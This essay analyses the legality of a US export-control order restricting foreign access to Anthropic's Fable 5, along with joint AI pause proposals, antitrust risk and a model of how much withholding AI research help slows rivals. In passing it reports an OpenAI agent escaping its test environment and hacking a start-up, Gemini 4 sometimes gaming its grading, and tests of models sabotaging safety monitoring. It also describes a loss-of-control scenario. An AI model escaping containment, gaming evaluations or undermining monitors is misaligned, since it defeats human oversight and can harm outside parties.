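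The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless made the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argued that export law has long covered intangible technology, and that if officials believe foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't establish that using a model over the internet is an export, and BIS can't require a license unless there is an export.

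### Is using a model an export?

If a French engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back a few paragraphs. Lutnick's letter treated this as an export of the model. It also treated the same exchange with a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa as an export, under the deemed export rule.

Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. They affect different people and raise different legal problems.

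| Target of the control | When Anthropic would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters (weights) | When foreign employees get access to the parameters | Doesn't reach ordinary customers |
| Particular answers | When an answer contains controlled information | Officials have to say which information they control |
| Any use of the model | Whenever a foreign person sends a request | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

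The letter relied on the last of these. To apply it to the engineer in Boston, the government has to show that Anthropic "released" technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A foreign student who reads a manufacturer's secret furnace settings off a screen has learned those settings, but the engineer in Boston has learned nothing about the billions of numbers inside Fable 5 or how Anthropic trained it.

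The engineer in Lyon has an even simpler argument, because BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over a network, without giving them a copy, is not an export. For example, an accountant in Lyon who uses an American company's tax software online gets a tax return but not the program. According to Mayer Brown, companies throughout the industry have relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when it sent the letter to Anthropic.

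Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the government will respond with an argument about distillation. If a company can copy many of Fable 5's abilities by training a model on its answers, giving the company access might amount to giving it Fable 5 itself.

The essay replies by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this, though it is slow and difficult. Export law still doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the essay argues that the chance of someone distilling a model shouldn't be enough to create a deemed export either.

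This comparison helps the engineer in Boston but not the one in Lyon, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. The comparison also makes distillation sound more hypothetical than it is, since Chinese companies had allegedly been distilling Claude on a large scale.

A better reply to the distillation argument is that a distiller doesn't receive the item named in the letter. It trains a different model, with different parameters, and never sees Anthropic's methods. The argument would also apply to nearly every hosted model. Most of the campaigns Anthropic later described targeted its Opus models, which Lutnick left available worldwide. Under the rules as they stood in June, the engineers in Lyon and Boston were probably not receiving exports of Fable 5.

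### Can one answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein also raised a theory that avoids most of these problems. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item they cover. If an answer from Claude contains such information, Anthropic has clearly released it to whoever asked, even though the model stayed on the server.

The theory fits hacking fairly well. The United States controls technology for developing intrusion software, so an answer that explains a new exploit might qualify, unless the user needed it to report the flaw or respond to an attack.

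US export controls can also cover help with chip design. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company asks Claude how to lay out an AI chip fast enough to need an export licence. The United States restricts know-how for developing such chips as well as the chips themselves. If Claude's answer includes something the company needs to reach that speed, sending it to China looks much like an American engineer emailing it there. A textbook explanation would be exempt because it is already public. The engineer could probably also get the full answer legally while working in California, since BIS exempted deemed exports from its 2022 chip controls.

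It is harder to argue that kernels are necessary, because a fast kernel makes a chip more useful but the chip works without it.

Advice on splitting a training run across 10,000 chips may be necessary for building a frontier model, but that matters only if export rules restrict the model itself. BIS has now removed model parameters from its control list. The theory could therefore cover help with designing advanced chips but miss most help with training, even though Anthropic restricts some of both. To use the theory against AI research in general, a government would first have to put AI models, or the methods for making them, back on the list.

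*Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't mention their answers, or say which controlled items those answers might help someone make. And the answers didn't exist yet, so users had at most potential access to them.

Licensing individual answers would be unworkable because BIS takes about two months to process a licence and Claude answers in seconds. Anthropic would instead have to train a classifier to recognise and refuse requests for controlled information. The company could be prosecuted for letting a dangerous answer through but not for blocking a harmless one, so its lawyers would want the classifier to block a great deal.

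### The control on model weights

The government had already tried to control AI models through their weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added an entry, 4E091, to the control list. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach the threshold.

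Weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. They are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Sending that file to a data centre in another country is an export in the ordinary sense.

A control on weights wouldn't have stopped the engineer in Lyon from using Fable 5, because the weights never leave the servers when a customer asks a question. It would most affect developers' own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the long run make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

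The Trump administration announced in a May 2025 press release that it was rescinding the rule, but officials had only told their staff not to enforce it. On 12 May 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS didn't formally remove the entry on weights until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

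When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still contained a control on the weights of advanced models, but his department was refusing to enforce it. He relied instead on a vaguer power, and used it to restrict far more people than the control on weights would have.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that Fable 5 counted as informational material, a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from sanctions.

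Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the government backed down before a court could decide how far its power went. BIS could send another company a similar letter, and that company would know no more than Anthropic did about whether the letter was legal.

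Anthropic had good reasons to comply with the order first and dispute it later. It faced criminal penalties, had just filed for a stock market listing and needed the government's cooperation for future releases. If companies are too frightened to challenge a government power in court, that power can work nearly as well as one that courts have approved.

### Bills on remote access

Congress was already considering whether to extend export law to remote use. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they can't legally buy. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. According to Baker McKenzie, the government would first have to determine that using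 the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

Mayer Brown argued that Congress wouldn't be considering the bill if BIS already had this power. The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, and its Senate sponsors said when they introduced their version that the 2018 act doesn't explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). But it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

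If the House bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have argued much more easily that a question typed in Lyon was covered, but he would still have needed a basis for controlling the model itself. The Senate version deals with "cloud infrastructure services". According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that wording is too narrow even for the bill's main purpose, which is to control rented chips. It is less clear that it would cover a chatbot.

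The Senate had not passed either version by early December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was then urging colleagues to pass several export-control measures as part of the annual defence bill. These may include one on remote access. If nothing passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

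BIS didn't wait, and in November it issued a rule that controls remote use by licensing the supply of chips instead. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Because the licence applies to supplying the chips, BIS doesn't have to claim that renting them out is an export. The rule covers advanced chips and associated software and technology, not the use of AI models, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from asking Claude for help with training code.

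Some lawmakers want a separate power to shut down dangerous models. In July, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the letter questioning Lutnick's order. The two positions are consistent, because a law written for the purpose could specify what officials have to prove and how a company can appeal, which the order did not. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process.

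### Nationality is a poor filter

The order was very effective at stopping access. The government sent one letter to one company, and within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Officials who tried to stop people from copying encryption software never had nearly as much control.

The order's definition of a foreign person covered about 96% of the world's people, hardly any of whom work for a hostile intelligence service. It included a British security researcher in London but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. Nationality also doesn't indicate whether someone will misuse a model, and by relying on it, the order barred some people at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

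The order mostly hurt people the government had no quarrel with. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Vetted partners had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did, and they lost access too. American customers lost Fable 5, although the order wasn't aimed at them. Chinese hackers could apparently still use Kimi for the ability described in Amazon's report.

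The same thing would happen if a government restricted access by nationality to slow foreign AI research. Many researchers at American universities and AI companies are foreign citizens, so a ban would slow American laboratories as well as foreign ones. Chinese developers would try to reach the model through resellers, as they already do. A developer with months to prepare could check its users' identities and keep serving Americans, but it would have to check every employee of every customer.

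Headquarters and ownership are better filters than nationality because they identify the organisation that would benefit from the help. BIS used both in its November rule, and Anthropic has used ownership in its country ban since 2025. Organisations can evade these filters through shell companies, but a Chinese doctoral student in Boston wouldn't lose access because of her nationality.

The government dropped its nationality restriction after 18 days. It restored foreigners' access once Anthropic had a stricter classifier, which limited what anyone, American or foreign, could ask Fable 5 to do. A government that wanted to restrict help with AI research could similarly press Anthropic to widen the classifier it already runs for that purpose, perhaps without sending a second letter.

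## Restricting everyone: agreements among developers and limits on their own use

A wider classifier would still apply only to Anthropic's customers, and the company's own engineers would keep using Claude to build its successors. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to this on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release. He wrote that Anthropic had "chosen the opposite of the safe path", because the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's power over everyone else would grow (quoted in Willison, 2026).

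### Howard's alternative

Howard proposed barring only the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research. He doesn't want to slow AI research and would rather open it up to more people, but he argued that a company that has the best model and thinks progress is too fast should start by restricting itself.

The frontier can still advance under this rule, although he wrote that it would stop "by definition". Suppose laboratory A has the best model and laboratory B is three months behind. B may use A's model for its research and A may not, so B eventually overtakes A. B then has to stop using its own new model, and A can start using it. The frontier moves each time they swap places. The rule would probably slow progress a little, because the leader always has to work with the second-best model, but the leader loses very little if the top few models are nearly equal.

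The rule would also reward secrecy. A company that never released its best model would never top a public ranking, so it could keep using that model. This is a realistic problem, since Axios reported in August that Anthropic had built a stronger model and had no plan to release it.

Anthropic could restrict itself more simply by screening its own engineers' requests with the classifier it uses on customers' requests. The classifier already exists, but outsiders would have no way to know whether it was switched on. The restriction would also slow Anthropic's own work considerably, because Claude writes most of the company's code.

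Howard's objection is strong if Anthropic wants to slow the whole field, but much weaker if Anthropic only wants to keep careless developers from catching up, because then the leader has to stay ahead.

### Why a lone leader keeps going

Anthropic had already explained why it wouldn't stop alone in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June. It wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads.

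If the leading developer pauses alone and its rivals keep working at their usual speed, the pause can delay the frontier by no more than the developer's lead. For example, if the leader is three months ahead and stops for six, its closest rival catches up after three months and is in front when the pause ends. The rival may catch up even sooner if the leader keeps selling its best model during the pause.

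This is a good argument for a leader that really is more careful than its rivals, but nearly every leader can believe that about itself. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that if every laboratory thinks it is the careful one, they will all conclude that they should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

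Anthropic's argument also doesn't address Howard's complaint about power, because a company gains the same commercial advantage from staying ahead whether its motive is safety or profit.

### Anthropic's call for a joint pause

In the same essay, Anthropic described three ways AI development could go. Progress could level off, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. Models could do much of the research while people still choose its direction and judge the results, and Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this outcome. Or models could design and build their own successors without people. In that case, rare failures in today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control of the models.

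Anthropic therefore wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It expects it would slow or pause its own development if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped. It did not commit to a date or capability level at which it would want a pause.

Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic leaves these questions open and has promised to hold discussions about them. It notes that governments have verified arms treaties before, such as the one that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued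 could take the lead.

A pause in automated research would probably be even harder to verify than a pause in training. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector knows what to look for. When an engineer asks Claude to improve training code, the request runs on the same kind of chips as a customer's question about a spreadsheet. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the company's internal requests, which contain its most valuable secrets. Developers that wanted a workable agreement would probably limit training runs rather than each other's use of models.

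Some people doubted the essay's forecast or the motives for publishing it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the call to be ready to slow down came from one of the fastest-moving companies. Governments may not want a pause either, since those that rely on a company's models for offensive cyber operations have a reason to want better ones. The Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to help it conduct such operations.

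In November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sounded as though it expected to stop. Willison quoted a prediction that Claude would be able to find "compute multipliers" (ways to get more out of the same computing power) "entirely by itself". He also linked to OpenAI's account of how its research was accelerating.

### What OpenAI's and Google's policies require

In METR's December 2025 comparison, six developers had safety policies that covered automated AI research. All of them except Amazon also set conditions for halting development of a model. OpenAI and Google define their levels for AI research most precisely.

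| Level | Definition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Protect the model with stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
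| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security; make a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Take the same steps, with still stronger security |

Neither company's policy requires it to limit what customers may ask about AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before the release of a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, but for self-improvement at that level it lists only security controls.

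OpenAI's Critical level also requires a much larger speedup than the one Anthropic treats as a sign of serious risk. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold increase in the pace of development, while Anthropic's is a sustained doubling. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, it would take four weeks at OpenAI's threshold and 10 at Anthropic's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that unrestricted access to a model at its acceleration level could help a "threat actor" build more powerful models. Anthropic makes a similar argument for restricting customers, but Google uses it to argue for protecting the model's parameters from theft. That makes some sense, because a thief could use the model indefinitely without safeguards, while a developer can monitor customers and close their accounts. But a rival that pays for access could still get much of the same help. Google's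 possible safeguards include user verification and measures against large-scale misuse, so it could restrict such customers without changing the framework.

Google comes closer than OpenAI to limiting its own use. It counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal use. Before allowing this with a model that has reached either level, its managers must accept a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Google does not have to make this case before it continues developing the model. The managers also work for the company that would benefit from the faster research.

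### The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 safety documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of the model's skill at AI research. In one, the model had to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It fixed 32 of them (78%), which is below the score OpenAI would treat as a sign of the High level. In six other tasks, it had to rediscover misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had found in real experiments. The skill that speeds up a rival's research can therefore also help someone check whether a model is safe.

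In another test, GPT-6 Astra performed strongly at writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. Anthropic's classifier restricts similar work, namely kernels for "certain non-standard chips". OpenAI instead measures this ability as a possible warning about its own pace of research, but the safeguards it describes for customers cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Google's safety post on Gemini 4, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though it sometimes tried to game its grading during training. These findings matter for Google's own use of the model, because a model that does AI research inside the company could interfere with the systems that monitor it, but they have little bearing on which customers should get its help.

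### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI slowed its own work in August 2026 without waiting for other developers. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It did this because its agent had hacked a start-up in July and because there was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

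During the slowdown, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored the models more closely. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. Many research jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. The company said all this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

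So a leading developer can restrict its own research when it is worried enough. But OpenAI was worried about what its models might do during training and testing, and slowing down reduces that danger whatever rivals do. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is about a different danger, the speed of the whole field, which one company can do much less to reduce.

The episode also suggests how OpenAI might apply its Critical level for self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, let work that met the new rules continue, and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards adequate. It might need longer to specify safeguards for a model that can do all of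 its research, but the framework sets no minimum length for a halt.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The law normally forbids competing companies from agreeing to produce less. If the three largest bakeries in a town agreed to stop selling bread on Mondays, customers would have less choice and the bakeries could charge more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

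Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by showing a good reason. These usually include agreements to limit output. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to stop developing new models for six months, a court could see it as the bakeries' agreement on a larger scale.

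A safety argument might fail even if a court were willing to weigh benefits and harms. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. AI developers could argue that their products threaten people who never bought them, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that. But a company that tested this argument in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

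An agreement's legal risk depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one company's model fails, that company pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but they are unlikely to all pause. A signed agreement among the companies carries the most risk. A third version, in which each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, is easier to defend than a signed agreement, though one company's failed test still stops another's work. The notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement.

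An agreement to withhold AI R&D assistance could carry even more antitrust risk than an agreement to pause. Suppose the leading developers agreed to install a classifier like Fable 5's. They would keep using their own models for research while jointly refusing a service to companies that want to compete with them. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and courts treat some group boycotts as illegal per se. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply when a company acts alone, so Anthropic took much less legal risk by restricting Fable 5 on its own than it would have by persuading its rivals to join.

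### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

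The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed to something. Several executives publicly holding the same opinion is weak evidence of an agreement. But Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it expected to pause if others did, which reads a little like an offer. If a rival publicly accepted it, the subscribers' case would be easier to make.

Amodei and Altman may both be right about the kind of work each had in mind. OpenAI needed no waiver to slow its own training in August, and any company can improve its own safeguards. A joint pause is different because competitors would have to discuss when they will stop and start.

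Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already asked the public for comments on guidance about collaboration between competitors. Such guidance would help companies decide what they can discuss, but it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because federal officials can't promise that customers or state governments won't sue. A narrow exemption passed by Congress could offer more protection, but companies might use it to cover ordinary collusion.

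### Laws and voluntary commitments

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming. The Center for AI Safety suggested that a government willing to block models over hacking could also prohibit companies from fully automating AI development.

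A proposal in Congress could make it harder for states to do this. The draft Great American AI Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would require independent audits of frontier developers and override local laws on AI development, but leave in place laws on how people use AI. A state ban on automated AI research would presumably count as a law on development. Like the remote access bills, the proposal will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it by January.

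California's Senate Bill 53 may give companies' own promises some legal force. As METR quotes it, the law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to meet this requirement, breaking its promise to halt at the Critical level could violate state law. But OpenAI can revise the framework, and said in August that it would.

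The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Hiring an auditor doesn't restrict automated research, but an auditor with access to several companies' systems could do some of the checking a joint pause would require, if the companies let it look at how they use their own models.

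## How much time a restriction could buy

Withholding a model's help only slows rivals, whereas a joint pause would stop every participant for as long as it lasted. Nobody has measured how much withholding help slows them, but a rough calculation shows what the delay depends on, and there is some evidence on each of the calculation's inputs.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a rival plans a project that would take 12 months with the best model on the market, and the model's developer then withholds its help with some of the work. The delay depends on four quantities:

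- *f* is the share of the project's time that goes into restricted tasks.
- *r* is how many times as long those tasks take with the next-best model.
- *q* is the share of the restricted help that the rival gets anyway, for example through a reseller or by disguising its requests.
- *s* is the number of months until the rival can use an equally good model without the restriction.

With no restricted help at all, the rival would need an extra *f*(*r* − 1) months for every month it had planned. It still gets a share *q* of the help, so only 1 − *q* of that extra time remains. The work therefore takes *F* times as long, where

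*F* = 1 + *f*(*r* − 1)(1 − *q*)

This example uses *f* = 0.2, *r* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.5. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the second example below. Without the leak, restricted tasks would take 50% longer. The leak reduces that increase to 25%. Restricted tasks make up a fifth of the project, so the whole project takes 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% longer, or 12.6 months instead of 12.

Now suppose an equally good, unrestricted model appears after three months. By then the rival has done 3 ÷ 1.05 = 2.86 months of its planned work. It does the rest at its original speed, so it finishes 0.14 months (about four days) late.

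A much stronger restriction might have *f* = 0.6, *r* = 3 and *q* = 0.1. Then *F* is 1 + 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 = 2.08, and the project would take almost 25 months if no substitute appeared. If one appears after 12 months, the rival has done 5.8 months of its planned work and finishes about six months late.

In general, if the substitute arrives before the project ends, the delay is

*D* = *s*(1 − 1/*F*)

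This is always less than *s*, because at worst the rival could do nothing until the substitute arrived and then follow its original plan with equally good tools.

Both examples assume that the restricted work is spread evenly over the project. A rival that has to build its training software first would lose more time. In the first example, the restricted tasks would have taken 2.4 months without the restriction. If the rival does them all at the start, they take three months, and the delay is 18 days instead of four. A rival that expects a substitute soon can postpone these tasks and lose less time.

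The next table starts from the first example and raises one input at a time to its value in the second.

| Input changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 4 days |
| *q*, from 0.5 to 0.1 | 8 days |
| *f*, from 0.2 to 0.6 | 12 days |
| *r*, from 1.5 to 3 | 15 days |
| *s*, from 3 months to 12 | 17 days |
| All four | 6.2 months |

No single input raises the delay above three weeks. The delay reaches months only if the restriction covers much of the work, the next-best model is far worse, little help leaks, and no substitute appears for a long time.

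### How much slower is the next-best model?

Most estimates of how much models speed up research compare working with a model to working without AI. In April, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be without AI. The average answer was about four times, but the company estimated that its overall progress sped up by less than two times. In comments that Anthropic published in the Fable 5.1 system card, METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains.

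Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is plausible, but the amount of code merged is an imperfect measure of useful work. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

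None of these figures comes from a randomised trial. They all overstate the effect of a restriction, because a rival that loses the best model still has the next-best one. Suppose a task takes 12 hours without AI, three hours with the best model and four with the next-best. The best model makes the work four times as fast as it would be without AI, but *r* is only 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, because the rival can still use the next-best model.

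In Anthropic's tests in June, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model about twice as much as Opus 4.8, partly because Opus 4.8 usually stopped too early. That ratio compares the quality of the code and may overstate the difference in a rival's working time, because a rival could tell Opus 4.8 to keep going. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The gap was smaller on a kernel-writing task, where Mythos 5's best kernel ran 431 times as fast as the starting code and Opus 4.7's ran 372 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast.

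By September a model without the restriction was sometimes as good as the restricted one. Anthropic's CoBench test asks a model to find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers had solved, using the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time. Opus 5, which has no classifier for AI development, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful in practice and might have scored lower because it investigated more briefly. Either way, *r* is probably close to 1 for this kind of debugging.

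METR got a different result with a contest to train a small language model quickly. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. So *r* depends heavily on the task. None of these tests covers the tasks Anthropic restricts, which are chip design and training across thousands of chips, and *r* could be much higher for those.

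### How much AI has sped up the leading developers

A restriction can't slow a developer down by more than AI speeds it up. If AI doubles a developer's pace, losing every model would double the length of its projects, and *F* would be 2. The slowdown in the second example, where *F* is 2.08, is therefore about what such a developer would see if it lost all AI. A rival that can still use Opus 5 will slow down much less.

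Anthropic's own estimates stayed below a doubling through the summer. But in September it warned that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. METR found that the company's progress had become roughly twice as fast, and guessed that this was mostly because of AI, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. METR compared the new pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, when the company was already using weaker models, so AI's full effect could be somewhat larger. But METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

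The other new evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, which OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

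This change is striking, but it only weakly suggests that AI was the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have made several quick gains with computing power it already had. AI tools improved fairly steadily over this period, so a sudden break at about the time of one model fits this explanation well. AI may still have sped up the fixes or the later models.

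Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore can't be read as a sevenfold change in the pace of research, and using 7 as *r* in the formula would be a serious mistake.

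### How much of the work is restricted, and how much help leaks

The only public clue to *f* is Anthropic's June estimate of how much traffic its hidden limits would affect. That estimate could mean 3% or 30% of an affected organisation's requests, depending on how many it sends. It also counts requests, whereas *f* is a share of working time. A request that has an agent work on training software all night counts the same in the traffic figures as a question that takes ten seconds to answer.

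The restricted tasks may also contribute more or less to progress than their share of research time suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same scores by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. Anthropic's October examples of restricted work don't include collecting or filtering data. If Patel and Han's result holds for large models, a rival could make a lot of progress through work that the classifier doesn't restrict.

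However, these experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a frontier model. Frontier developers also need software that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together, which experiments of that size don't require. A bad version of that software can delay everything else, so *f* could understate how much the restriction matters.

There is even less evidence on *q*. Anthropic has not published a test of how often people get past its AI development classifier. The distillation campaigns it describes show that rivals could access Claude despite Anthropic's bans, but not that they got restricted help from Fable. Zhipu's failed attempt to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity suggests that a classifier can keep *q* low for a particular subject, but cybersecurity requests may be easier to recognise than ordinary-looking training code.

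### How soon a substitute arrives

Open-weight models set an upper limit on *s* for most rivals, because anyone with enough chips can run them without the developer's permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model that had scored at least as well and counted the days between them.

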